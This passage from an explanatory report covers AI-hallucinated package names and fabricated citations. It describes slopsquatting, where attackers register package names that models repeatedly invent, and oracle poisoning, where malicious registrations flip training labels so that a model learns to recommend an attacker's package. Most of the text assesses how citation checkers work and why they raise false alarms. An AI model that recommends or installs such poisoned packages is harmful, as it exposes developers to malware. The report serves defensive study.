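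Some correct import names probably remain in the count, because the table Churilov used to recognise them covers only about 1,157 common ones, but the count also misses installation commands for tools other than pip and npm. The models could not search for a package or try to install it, as a coding agent would, and stronger models have come out since.

Models seem to invent few packages when given ordinary programming tasks. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) tested six models on 189 tasks from a standard collection and found that the rate of invented packages was close to zero after allowing for differences between import and install names. The models invented packages mainly when the prompts concerned niche or made-up libraries. In Churilov's study, too, models invented fewer packages when answering questions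 from Stack Overflow than when answering questions that a model had written from package descriptions.

### Slopsquatting

Willison's argument relies on invented names producing an error, but an invented package name does so only until somebody registers it. An attacker who notices that models keep inventing a certain name can publish a malicious package under it. When a model next suggests the name and a developer tries to install it, pip installs the attacker's code instead of returning an error. Hillah and colleagues credit Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with coining the term *slopsquatting* for this attack in April 2025. The term combines "AI slop" with "typosquatting", the older trick of registering common misspellings of popular packages.

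The attack depends on models repeating the same invented names, which they often do. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never came back in 39%. Most invented names came from only one of the 16 models, which limited how many people an attacker could reach with one package. The 104 names in Churilov's list are more worrying because one registration could reach users of models from four companies.

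Registries block some of these names. PyPI has a list of prohibited names, and npm lets an organisation reserve a prefix for its members' packages. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented `@opentelemetry/auto`, but no outsider can register it because the `@opentelemetry` prefix is already taken. Four of the 104 names have the same protection. Little else stops an attacker, since anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm and neither reviews first uploads.

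Churilov found that people had registered only 25 of 2,282 invented package names, or about 1%, within roughly six months. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Researchers and defenders also register names to keep attackers from taking them, so a registration alone does not indicate an attack.

An accidental release made it possible to test whether publishing invented names encourages people to register them. Churilov had meant to share the list of names common to all five models only with security teams, but it was publicly available from April 30 to November 7, 2026. During that time, somebody registered one of the 104 names on the current list, and that package was empty. The rate was about the same among the names Churilov had not published (24 of 2,178). But the comparison is too small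 to show that publication is safe, because it could reliably have detected only an increase from 1% to about 10%.

Before the study began, attackers had already put malware in at least 23 of the packages that the models suggested, and the registries had removed it. In August 2026, *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reported that attackers had published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours. The malware ran as soon as a project imported one of them. Loupia connects the packages' plausible names with AI hallucinations, but such names can also deceive people who choose packages without a model's help.

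### Names that somebody has already registered

Looking up every package name before installing it is an ineffective defence, according to Spracklen and colleagues, because an attacker's package joins the list as soon as it is published. In a later article, *Package Hallucinations* (2025), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues add that an attacker can write convincing documentation and set up a code repository that imitates a legitimate project, so even a careful developer may be fooled. *PackMonitor* (2026) stops a model from writing unlisted names, but it can't remove this risk either.

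The wrong package need not be malicious. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented names and found a package for each on PyPI. One was `tabula`, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files, but the right package for that is `tabula-py`. `tabula` formats text as tables, and its last update was in 2012. A developer who installs it gets no error from pip and may not notice the mistake until the script fails.

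Schipper's examples came from *Names Can Hurt* (2026), by Raj and Sahu, who built a two-stage detector. The first stage looks up each name on PyPI and flags it if it is missing. The second examines the packages that do exist, relying mostly on how many maintainers they have and whether they link to a code repository. In 385 runs with two small open models, the detector flagged 179 package mentions as hallucinations. In half of these cases the name was already on PyPI, so a lookup alone would not have flagged it. About a third of the prompts were designed to provoke mistakes, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens in everyday use.

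Raj and Sahu's description of the registered packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes is probably too harsh on the models. Of the 90 flags on registered names, 36 were for `pil`, and another 18 were for `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` and `skimage`. All six are correct import names for well-known packages, apart from the capital letters in `PIL`. The detector collects names from import lines as well as installation commands, so many of these flags may have been false alarms about correct code. Churilov had to remove the same confusion between import names and package names. A developer who copies one of these names from an import line into an installation command could still install the wrong package. But although half of the flagged names were registered, attackers had not necessarily claimed half of the names the models invented.

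Hillah and colleagues also look for signs that a registered package is suspicious, such as a recent registration date or a missing author. Their program flagged two real packages that a lookup would have accepted, but gave each only about a 30% chance of being a hallucination. They stress that both may be legitimate early-stage projects. A new and honest package can look much like a new and malicious one, so this check yields only a probability. Looking up a citation is also not enough, because the reference can lead to a real article that has nothing to do with the sentence.

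### Oracle poisoning

Researchers also use registries to train models, so a false entry can also affect what a model learns. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) describe one such method, called adaptive unlearning, in *LLM Ghostbusters*. A model writes code, and a program checks PyPI for every package the code names. Further training then makes the model more likely to name the listed packages and less likely to name the missing ones. The process repeats with new prompts so that the model learns to avoid inventing packages in general, not just the ones it has already invented. The method reduced the rate of invented packages by 88% in a small DeepSeek coding model and by 78% in a larger one.

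In this method PyPI serves as the *oracle*, the source that labels each answer right or wrong. If an attacker registers an invented name before the lookup, the label changes from wrong to right, and training makes the model more likely to recommend the attacker's package. The training process can't detect this, because a malicious registration looks the same as a legitimate one. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues call this *oracle poisoning* and recommend training with a saved copy of the registry that somebody has checked for malicious packages. The few registrations that Churilov found suggest that the problem is rare so far.

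*LLM Ghostbusters* also proposes using the method with bibliographic databases, which it groups with package registries as sources of definite answers. This is risky because a bibliographic database is a record rather than a registry. A model trained this way would learn to avoid invented articles, but also real works that the database happens to lack. False entries in scholarly indexes could poison the training just as malicious packages can. Using the DOI system as the oracle would show definitively whether each DOI is registered, but a model could pass that check by attaching valid DOIs to articles that don't exist, unless the training also compared the registered title and authors with the reference.

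## How software checks whether a cited work exists

A valid DOI supports a reference only if the title and authors registered under it match those in the reference. Software can make this comparison and can also search for works cited without an identifier. Most checking programs follow the same steps, but they differ in which details they compare, how closely those details must match and which verdicts they can return.

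### The procedure

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, the audit of 50 survey papers about AI, describes every step of its program:

1. Extract the reference list and separate it into single references.
2. Split each reference into fields such as title, authors, venue (the journal or conference), year, DOI and arXiv number.
3. If there is a DOI, look it up. If it exists, compare the title registered for it with the cited title. If the two are at least 85% alike, return "verified". If they are less than 50% alike, note that the DOI belongs to another work. If the DOI does not exist, note that instead.
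4. If there is an arXiv number, compare the cited title with the preprint's latest title and its original one, since authors sometimes rename their papers. A similarity of at least 85% again means "verified".
5. If neither identifier has confirmed the reference, search Crossref and OpenAlex and keep the record with the most similar title. The same 85% applies.
6. If step 4 or 5 finds the work but an identifier was wrong, return "metadata error" instead of "verified".
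7. If no title has reached 85%, return "identifier mismatch" when the DOI belongs to another work, "grey literature" for web pages, software and datasets, "partial match" when the best title reaches 50%, "not checked" when a lookup failed, and "not found" in all other cases.

The program returned "verified" for 8,645 of 9,281 references, or 93%. It returned "identifier mismatch", "partial match" or "not found" for 326. A second search for these 326 also compared authors, and a person then reviewed them with help from Claude. All 13 fabricated references that the audit reported were among these 326.

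The first two steps are harder than they look. A compiler's parser can follow a published grammar, while authors format references in dozens of styles and often depart from all of them. Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, describe Hallucinator, a checker they built while chairing computer science conferences. They found it hard to tell where the author list ends and the title begins, and eventually wrote rules for 20 reference formats. The audit avoided much of this difficulty by reading the LaTeX files used to typeset the papers, but reviewers often have only a PDF.

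Other programs use a trained model to find the fields. *HALLUCITECHECKER* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) uses a small neural network that labels each part of a reference as one of 18 fields. It runs on a laptop without an internet connection, so no one has to upload a confidential manuscript to an outside service, which may break a conference's rules. *Hallucination Detector* (Neralla, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, which can split the same reference differently on different runs, occasionally changing the verdict.

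Programs also differ in the order of their lookups. CiteTracer, which Li, Lin and Ma (2026) present in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, starts with the lookup that takes the least work, checking a stored collection of known references. It then follows any links in the reference, queries eight scholarly sources at once, and finally searches the web. It stops as soon as it has enough evidence that the reference is correct, so it can usually confirm a correct reference early but has to go through every stage for an invented one.

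### How alike two titles are

The percentages in the procedure come from the *edit distance* between two titles, also called the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one title into the other, where a change inserts, deletes or replaces one character. If *d* is the edit distance and *L* is the length of the longer title, then

similarity = 1 − *d* / *L*

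*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026), a collection of references for testing such programs, gives the example of "Attention Is All You Want", a false version of the well-known paper "Attention Is All You Need". The titles differ in four of their 25 characters, including spaces, so their similarity is 1 − 4/25, or 84%. The audit's program would call this a partial match, by a margin of one percentage point. Sakai and colleagues set their threshold at 90% and would reject it too.

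The same four letters lower the similarity less in a longer title. An 80-character title would still be 95% similar, even if those letters changed the subject of the paper. The audit therefore also requires every word of five or more letters in the cited title, apart from common ones, to have a close counterpart in the record. That rule doesn't help with "Want", which has only four letters.

Requiring identical titles would reject too many correct references, because a database may omit a paper's subtitle or encode an accented letter differently. The audit handles subtitles by also comparing the parts of a title before and after a colon. But a lower similarity threshold accepts more false titles, and no percentage cleanly separates correct references from false ones. The first search returned 277 partial matches, most of them real works. Eight of the 13 fabricated references were among them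 because their titles resembled those of real works.

### Why authors matter

A title comparison cannot catch a reference that gives a real title and the wrong authors. When Stringhini and Blackburn asked ChatGPT 5.2 for prominent papers on fuzzing, one answer had the right title, conference and year for a 2018 paper about a tool called QSYM, but all five authors were wrong. The audit's program would have marked this reference "verified" in step 5, because it compares authors only after a title fails to match. The audit may therefore have missed fabricated references of this kind.

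How many false references the software misses depends on how often only the authors are wrong, and the evidence on this conflicts. In *CITEANCHOR*, Tong, Nie and Zhang (2026) studied 423 false references from real manuscripts and traced 252 of them each to a single real work. In 185 of the 252 (73%), only the authors were wrong. But when Kim and colleagues classified 72 false references from three earlier investigations, only three had a correct title with the wrong authors, while 40 were complete inventions. The difference probably comes from how the references were collected. Tong and colleagues took theirs from *CiteAudit*, which counts any substantial mismatch as false, so they include ordinary human mistakes.

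Programs that do compare authors also have to decide how much a mismatch counts. *CiteAudit* scores each field 1 if it is consistent with the record and 0 if it is not, then multiplies the scores, so one wrong field is enough for the verdict "fake". To avoid rejecting too many citations, the program allows for differences in how authors write their names and for changes of year or venue between a preprint and its published version.

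Neralla and colleagues instead add up similarity scores for the title (*t*), authors (*a*) and journal or conference (*j*), each from 0 to 100:

*S* = 0.60*t* + 0.25*a* + 0.15*j*

A reference is rated "verified" from 80 points, "partial" from 60 and "likely hallucinated" below that. A perfect title match alone earns 60 points, so a reference with a real title is never rated "likely hallucinated" if the search finds the right record. The author score depends on the share of cited surnames that appear in the record. Three of the five surnames in the QSYM reference (Yun, Kim and Lee) do, although with different first names. The reference would therefore score 60 + 15 + 15 = 90 points and be rated "verified". If the program can't read the author names, it uses the title score in their place, so wrong authors don't lower the score.

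Even so, authors are the most informative field in this program. Neralla and colleagues tested it on 100 fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. The average title score was 62, because many of the invented titles resembled real ones. Of the 47 references that the program labeled likely hallucinated and whose authors it could read, 45 had an author score below 30. The program would make better use of this field if it gave authors more weight or always required a closer look when they didn't match at all.

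### "Not found" and "not checked"

A lookup may return no answer because a database is down, limits the number of queries or blocks automated ones. This doesn't show that the cited work doesn't exist, just as pip's failure to reach PyPI doesn't show that a package doesn't exist. Churilov likewise put package names in an "unknown" category when the lookups disagreed. A citation checker needs separate verdicts too, with "not found" meaning that every search finished without a match and "not checked" meaning that at least one did not finish.

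The program that Neralla and colleagues tested does not make this distinction. It relies on a single database, Semantic Scholar, which sometimes returns nothing when it receives too many queries. The program then gives the reference a score of zero, which falls in the range for "likely hallucinated". A valid reference can therefore look fabricated until somebody runs the program again.

Such failures are common when many people check references at once. Stringhini and Blackburn report that OpenAlex was down on the day of a conference deadline. During the audit's second search, the computer science database DBLP blocked automated queries, and arXiv's title search stopped working partway through. That search left 23 references unchecked, none of which turned out to be fabricated.

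A careful program also distinguishes between kinds of failed lookup. Kim and colleagues flag a DOI only if the DOI system replies that no such DOI exists. They draw no conclusion from a timeout, a block or a server error.

Checking individual fields requires the same care. Li and colleagues label each field as match, mismatch or missing. If a database record has no page numbers, it can neither confirm nor contradict the ones in the reference. CiteTracer also has a "potential" class for cases that bibliographic records cannot settle, such as an author's nickname or a blog post. *CiteAudit* allows only "real" and "fake", so even doubtful references must be given one of those labels.

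### What it takes to find each kind of error

*HALLMARK* contains 2,526 references, of which 1,490 are false. Kim and colleagues made most of the false ones by altering real references and sorted them into 14 types. The table arranges these types by the evidence a checker needs.

| Evidence needed | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The reference alone | Year in the future | 2030 |
| | Placeholder authors | John Doe and Jane Smith |
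| One lookup | DOI that does not exist | 10.9999/nips2024.1847 |
| | Invented venue | "Intl. Conf. on Advanced AI Systems" |
| Comparison with records of real works | Real title, wrong authors | The QSYM reference |
| | Real authors, invented title | "A Novel Approach" |
| | Title changed by a word or two | "Attention Is All You Want" |
| | Real work, wrong venue | A NeurIPS paper cited as an ICML paper |
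| | Preprint cited as a published paper | A preprint cited as a NeurIPS paper |
| | Preprint with a wrong venue and year | A preprint with a new conference and a later year |
| | Most authors missing | First and last author only, without "et al." |
| | Real DOI, invented details | A DOI that leads to a paper with another title |
| | Details merged from several works | Authors of one paper, title of another |
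| A search that finds nothing | Complete but plausible invention | A realistic title, authors and venue for a paper nobody wrote |

The closest equivalent to a syntax error is an error visible in the reference itself. The best example is a wrong check digit in a book's ISBN. The check digit is the last digit, and it depends on all the others. For a 13-digit ISBN, you multiply the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and add the results, and the total must be a multiple of 10. The digits of 978-0-306-40615-7 give 100. If the last digit were 8, the total would be 101, and a program could reject the number without looking anything up. Passing this test means little, however, because about one in ten invented numbers will pass by chance. DOIs have no general check digit, so a program has to look them up.

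Most other rules of this kind are guesses about what references usually look like. The program that Kim and colleagues use for preliminary checks flags any reference dated before 1900. That works for their collection of recent papers, but it would flag Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). They recommend relaxing the rule for older literature.

A program can detect a nonexistent DOI or an invented conference with a single lookup. In most other errors, each detail may be real and only the combination false, so the program has to find the right record and compare the reference's fields with it. Type checking is similar in that a number and a piece of text can each be valid but not fit together in an operation. But a type checker is given the values to check, while a citation checker has to work out which record the reference was meant to describe. If the whole reference is invented, no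 such record exists, and the only evidence is that a search finds nothing.

Each reference in *HALLMARK* also comes with the expected results of six small tests:

- whether the DOI exists
- whether the title exists
- whether the authors match
- whether the venue is real and correct
- whether the required fields are complete
- whether the databases agree with each other

Kim and colleagues gave each reference its own set of tests, an idea they took from a collection of programming tasks in which each task has its own tests. The results show which part of a reference a checker failed to examine. If one word of the title is changed, the reference fails only the tests for the title and for agreement between databases, so a checker that looks up only the DOI will accept it.

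The 14 types include both serious and trivial errors. Kim and colleagues created some of the slightly altered titles by only removing a hyphen or switching between British and American spelling. A reader could still find the paper easily, so accepting such a reference is sensible, but *HALLMARK* counts this as a missed error.

### Chimeric references

A *chimeric reference* combines details of real works into a description of a work that does not exist. Each detail is plausible, and some are correct. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* classifies nine of its 13 fabricated references as chimeric, and two of them show how such a reference can pass the procedure.

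One citation is to a paper whose title begins "REPE: Representation and Prediction-Level Alignment" and then names two language-understanding tasks. It lists the authors as Zhang, Chen and Zhao and the venue as the 2024 EMNLP conference. REPE is a real method, but Zhu, Cheng, Chen and three colleagues published it at the 2024 ACL conference, under a long title that begins "Code-Switching Can be Better Aligners".

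The reference looks normal, and its DOI has the right form and even the right prefix for the conference, but the real paper has a different DOI. No paper has the cited title, so looking up the DOI can't confirm the reference. A title search may find the real paper, but the two titles share only a few words and are far less than 85% alike. The program therefore returns "identifier mismatch", "partial match" or "not found", depending on where the DOI leads and what else the search finds. It would return the same labels for many real works with messy references. Comparing the author lists doesn't settle the matter either, because Chen is on both. Somebody has to read the reference, recognise the name REPE and find the paper it came from.

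The other reference cites Self-Refine, a method by Madaan and colleagues in which a language model improves its own answers. It gives the correct arXiv number, 2303.17651, but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. A checker that only tests whether the number exists and leads to a paper on Self-Refine will accept the false reference.

Comparing titles may not help much. The real title, "Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback", has 52 characters. If the false title adds "with GPT-4" at the end, it has 63, and the similarity is 1 − 11/63, or 83%, just short of the threshold. But some software divides by the combined length of both titles, which gives 1 − 11/115, or 90%, and the reference passes. Only comparing the authors clearly exposes the false reference.

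That comparison works only if the search has found the right work. In the audit's second search, the comparison flagged only two of the nine chimeric references. The search did not find the real work for five others because their titles were too different from the originals, and the program classified the remaining two as real papers with altered titles.

### RefChecker

RefChecker deals with doubtful references by searching the web. According to its documentation, written by Russinovich, in *RefChecker*, the program first looks for each reference in Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and Crossref. It then sends a reference to a language model for a web search in any of four cases:

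- None of the databases has the work.
- The reference has at least three authors, and fewer than 60% of them match.
- The DOI or arXiv number leads to another paper.
- A link is broken or leads to another paper.

The model searches for the exact title, authors and venue, and rates the reference as a "likely", "uncertain" or "unlikely" fabrication.

These rules would probably catch both chimeric references. No database lists the REPE paper under its false title, and fewer than 60% of the surnames in the Self-Refine reference would match. The QSYM reference might pass unless the program also compares first names, because exactly 60% of its surnames are right.

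A web search can find reports and preprints that the databases lack, but a failed search doesn't prove that a work is invented. In one example from RefChecker's documentation, the tool rates a 2024 reference to "Llama guard" by "M. A. Research" as a likely fabrication. Llama Guard is a real safety model from Meta, and the author is probably "Meta AI Research" abbreviated as if it were a person's name.

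In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used RefChecker to audit accepted papers from three AI conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) and the security conference USENIX Security. They counted a reference as hallucinated only if the work did not exist or the author list was substantially wrong. They did not count wrong years or venues, outdated publication status or small differences in names as hallucinations.

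Without such a strict definition, most of the errors counted would be ordinary mistakes. The documentation's sample output for "Attention Is All You Need", a 2017 paper, reports 55 errors in 68 references. One of them is "Minh-Thang Luong" in place of "Thang Luong", although both names refer to the same person.

Usually less than 1% of references were hallucinated under the strict definition. But papers have long reference lists, and in 2025 roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two likely hallucinated references. Some papers had five or more, and a few of the likely fabrications were in award-winning papers. The numbers rose at several conferences after ChatGPT was released.

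GPTZero confirmed hallucinated references in 53 of the 4,841 accepted NeurIPS papers it scanned, far fewer than the roughly 240 that one in twenty would give. The definitions may differ, and a person verified each of GPTZero's cases, whereas Russinovich and colleagues describe theirs as likely. The true number could therefore be lower than 240, but 53 is probably too low, since GPTZero counted only cases it had flagged and then confirmed. The audit of survey papers found a share similar to RefChecker's, with at least two fabricated references in two of 50 papers, though that is a very small sample.

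In one scan of a whole conference, RefChecker cost about $0.04 per paper. At that price, checking all 4,841 NeurIPS papers would cost less than $200, not counting the time people need to review what the program flags.

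## Why correct references get flagged

In January 2026 the information systems researcher H. Kemal İlter posted a preprint reporting that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about AI could not be traced. İlter re-examined the data after a reader asked how that figure fitted the paper's breakdown of the failures. The corrected version, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, appeared in November and reports 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that could be checked, or 0.14%. None of the 13 was among the 939 citations behind the original 17.0%.

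Most of the gap came from how the first program read the papers. It extracted the reference lists from PDFs, a process that often loses spaces. The program recognised DOIs by a pattern that accepted any run of letters, digits, dots, colons and slashes. When the space after a DOI was missing, the pattern also captured the text that followed, and the program looked up `10.1145/3544548.3581340.URLhttps://doi.org/...`. No such DOI exists, so the program recorded a hallucinated identifier. Of the 154 citations it classed as broken links, 116 had extra text attached to the DOI and 33 had a DOI that was cut short, as in `10.48550/ar`.

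A much larger group, 737 of the 939, were citations the program had failed to parse. The first version called them parsing failures but still counted them in the 17.0%. Across all groups, 208 of the 939 match nothing in the papers' reference lists and were probably pieces of tables, captions or broken lines. İlter traced the other 731 to actual references. The second audit confirmed 652 automatically, and none of the rest was fabricated.

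The first program also found no citations in 16 of the 50 papers. Those papers contain a third of the references and nine of the 13 fabricated ones, so the program could not have caught most of the fabrications. Two other mistakes affected the conclusions İlter drew. The preprint described a stable rate over 16 months, although the papers span only four and a half, and nobody can reproduce its per-paper averages from the stored data.

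For the second audit, İlter used the papers' LaTeX files, which removed most of these errors. The automated results were still a poor guide to fabrication. The new program returned "not found" or "identifier mismatch" for 49 references, but only five of those were fabricated. It classed the other eight fabricated references as partial matches. Reporting all 49 as fabricated would have overstated the number of fabrications, 13, almost fourfold and missed most of the real ones. No second person checked İlter's verdicts on the 326 doubtful references.

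### Where the false alarms come from

Most of those 326 references were sound. İlter found 189 of the works as cited or under a later title. Another 79 were grey literature, mostly blog posts, model documentation, technical reports and theses. Of the rest, 19 were scholarly works missing from the databases, and 18 were real works with damaged entries.

A reference can be damaged before a checker sees it. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny and colleagues compared references in computing education papers with the publication records of the ACM, a large computing society. Their program found 1,278 references whose authors did not seem to match. In 450 cases, the program had picked the wrong record. The researchers examined the other 828 by hand and found 229 in which the reference was correct in the PDF but garbled in the ACM's machine-readable copy, often because "et al." had been dropped.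 İlter had the opposite problem, with correct source files and errors caused by the PDF. İlter also found two references with identifiers beginning 10.5555, which the ACM displays as DOIs but has never registered. A reference that copies one of these identifiers correctly will still fail every DOI lookup.

Gaps in database coverage are harder to repair. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, shows how much work this takes. Their first search, in a combined copy of Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, found no match for 4.9% of references. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove entries that were unlikely to be academic references, which cut the share to 2.33%. Extracting the titles again reduced it to 1.54% before they turned to Google Scholar. More than two thirds of the initial failures therefore came from incorrectly extracted titles and non-academic sources.

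A checker tuned to one field can also do badly in another. Kim and colleagues designed bibtex-updater, a rule-based checker, around the conventions of machine-learning papers, which give authors' full names and a single year of publication. Biomedical references often give only initials, and the online and print versions of an article may have different years. On one set of biomedical references, bibtex-updater flagged 37.5% of the correct ones. On a cleaner set, with every field copied from Crossref, it flagged 11.2% but returned no verdict on 71%.

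Comparing characters doesn't work when a title has been translated. The ICLR conference reported that its checker would flag a paper whose non-English title had been translated into English in the citation. Einstein's "Zur Elektrodynamik bewegter Körper" and "On the Electrodynamics of Moving Bodies" are the same paper, but no sensible similarity threshold would match them. Databases may list both titles for a paper that famous, but are less likely to for an ordinary article in Polish or Korean.

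A Dutch investigation found many other innocent explanations. Veerbeek's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* describes a search for fabricated references in 136,471 articles by researchers at Dutch universities. The works the software could not find included publications from before the internet, book chapters behind paywalls, conference papers that search engines had not indexed individually, and articles marked "submitted" or "forthcoming". Some references had the right authors, journal, volume and pages but a quite different title. The investigators contacted several of the researchers involved and found that the cause was often a technical fault, such as an error in their reference software. Fewer than one in ten of the references the team checked by hand were fabricated.

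### Recent papers and hasty agents

Correct references to new papers may be flagged because databases take time to add them. Language models that judge references from memory also know little about anything published after their training data ends. Kim and colleagues asked models to judge references without looking anything up. GPT-5.1 flagged 41% of correct references to papers from 2021 to 2023, and 76% of those to papers from 2024 and 2025. All 11 models tested flagged at least 94% of correct references to biomedical papers from 2026. In 89% of these false alarms, the model gave the date as the reason, for instance that 2026 was in the future.

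Models with later training data did better on the 2024 and 2025 papers. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 7% of the correct references and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 12%, about the same rates as for older papers. But the papers' records may have been in those models' training data, in which case the models would have the same trouble with the next year's papers.

Giving a model database access can increase false alarms. When Kim and colleagues let Sonnet 4.6 make up to five lookups per reference with bibtex-updater, its detection rate rose to 99%, but the share of correct references it flagged also rose, from 13% to 43%. GPT-5.1, with access to Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv, flagged 48% of correct references. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one lookup found no match.

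Suppose three databases each lack 10% of real papers and their gaps are unrelated. A rule that flags a reference when at least one database lacks it will flag 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, of real papers. A rule that requires all three to lack it will flag 0.1³, or 0.1%. In practice, the second rule would flag more than that because real gaps overlap: an obscure book is likely to be missing from every database. It would still avoid many false alarms, and Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if all the sources lack it or a record contradicts it.

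### Five checkers on the same references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026), of the German social science institute GESIS, tested five publicly available checkers on 104 references from three documents. They had first verified every reference by hand, judging 71 correct and 33 problematic. The problematic references included works that could not be found, as well as references with wrong venues, bad DOIs or mistakes about publication status.

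| Checker | Correct references flagged (of 71) | Problematic references missed (of 33) | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluCiteChecker | 20 | 15 | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 28 | 4 | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 34 | 2 | 48% |
| RefChecker | 36 | 1 | 47% |
| HalRef | 53 | 9 | 31% |

RefChecker missed only one problematic reference but flagged half of the correct ones. Its reports include warnings about small discrepancies, so some of the 36 false alarms may not be claims that the work was fabricated. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed almost half of the problematic references. HalRef flagged 73% of the problematic references and 75% of the correct ones, so in this test a flagged reference was no more likely to be problematic than an unflagged one. HalRef expects PDFs in the two-column format of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), and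 other layouts may have made it less accurate.

The test is small, and 26 of the 33 problematic references came from one document. Almost a third of the references in the test were problematic, a much larger share than in an ordinary paper, which makes the checkers look better than they would in ordinary use.

### The base-rate calculation

How far to trust a flag depends on how common bad references are as well as on how good the checker is. Let *b* be the base rate, the share of references that are bad. Let *D* be the detection rate, the share of bad references that the checker flags, and *F* the false alarm rate, the share of correct references that it flags. Out of all references, the checker rightly flags a share *bD* and wrongly flags a share (1 − *b*)*F*. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is therefore

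precision = *bD* / (*bD* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

Of the 12 language models that Kim and colleagues tested without lookups, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest false alarm rate (*F* = 0.050), with a detection rate of *D* = 0.476. Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic share of bad references for a conference. At that rate, 200 of 10,000 references would be bad, and the model would flag about 95 of them. It would also flag 5% of the 9,800 correct references, or 490. Only 95 of its 585 flags, about 16%, would be right.

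A rate of 2% is probably too high for non-existent works alone. Zhao and colleagues estimate that such works accounted for 0.39% of the references in new arXiv preprints in August 2025. At that rate, 39 of the 10,000 references would be bad. The model would catch about 19 of them and raise 498 false alarms, so its precision would fall to 3.6%, or about one correct flag in 28.

The same formula gives these results for other checkers in the study:

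| Checker | *D* | *F* | Precision at *b* = 2% | Precision at *b* = 0.39% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| Two-stage checker | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% | 9.5% |

The last column is rough because the detection rates come from a collection that also includes real works with wrong details, while the 0.39% covers only works that do not exist. But the order of the checkers stays the same at any base rate, because it depends on the ratio of *D* to *F*. This is why Gemini ranks above Sonnet despite catching only half as many bad references. A conference with enough reviewers might still prefer Sonnet, because it would miss far fewer.

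The two-stage checker first runs bibtex-updater, which rates each reference as verified, hallucinated or uncertain. It sends only the uncertain ones to Sonnet 4.6, so that the model can't overturn clear results. Sonnet can make up to five lookups, and the checker flags any reference that neither stage can settle. Kim and colleagues warn that the checker's score is an upper limit, because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the types of error in the test. On a second set of references, its false alarm rate was 5.8%.

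These results apply to particular models on particular dates. Kim and colleagues tested Gemini, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek on May 5, 2026, Sonnet on September 2 and the two-stage checker on September 21. Hosted models can change under the same name, and Opus 4.7 flagged 7.2% of correct references in May and 15.4% in September. Shorter instructions also changed the results, cutting GPT-5.1's false alarm rate from 58% to 21% on a sample of 150 references, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

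Newer models will probably do better, but the target is hard to meet. For half of the flags to be right, *bD* must equal (1 − *b*)*F*. If the checker catches nearly everything, *F* must be about as small as *b*. At a base rate of 0.39%, the checker could flag no more than about four of every thousand correct references.

İlter's second program came close to this. It flagged 49 of about 9,000 references, and 44 of those were not confirmed as fabrications. Its false alarm rate was therefore roughly 0.5%, a tenth of Gemini's. Even so, only one flag in ten was right, because fabrications were rare and the program caught only five of the 13.

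When a list contains no fabricated references, every flag is a false alarm. The librarian Tay took 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools that retrieve real papers before citing them, and ran them through a checker. The checker marked seven as particularly suspicious, but all seven were real. One was missing a word from its title, so "Cite Unseen" appeared as "Unseen".

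Flags are much more reliable on raw lists of references from a chatbot. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references and checked them against three databases. Between 11% and 57% had no confirmed match, depending on the model. A second check of a sample of 75 references that the program had classed as hallucinated found only eight real works. The models were mostly small, and the second check relied on a language model with web search. But the contrast with the audits of published papers is large, and the formula explains most of it. An author who checks a chatbot's suggestions before using them can take a flag far more seriously than an editor who checks a finished paper.

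The arithmetic is also unfavourable for whole papers. If a checker wrongly flags each correct reference with probability *F*, independently of the others, the chance that a paper with *n* correct references gets at least one flag is

1 − (1 − *F*)ⁿ

With 50 correct references and a false alarm rate of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. At a rate of 0.5%, it is 22%. Requiring two flags lowers that 22% to about 3%, which helps to explain why Veerbeek's team checked by hand only articles with at least two untraceable references. These figures assume that false alarms are independent, but a historian who cites one obscure book probably cites several. The two-reference rule also missed every article with a single fabricated reference, so the 208 articles the team found are a minimum.

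### How large audits allow for false alarms

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* estimates how many references are hallucinated without deciding which ones, because there are too many to check by hand. Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and PubMed Central, and tracked the share with no match in the databases. That share stayed fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and rose sharply afterwards. They treat the earlier level as the normal rate of false alarms and count only the excess as hallucinated.

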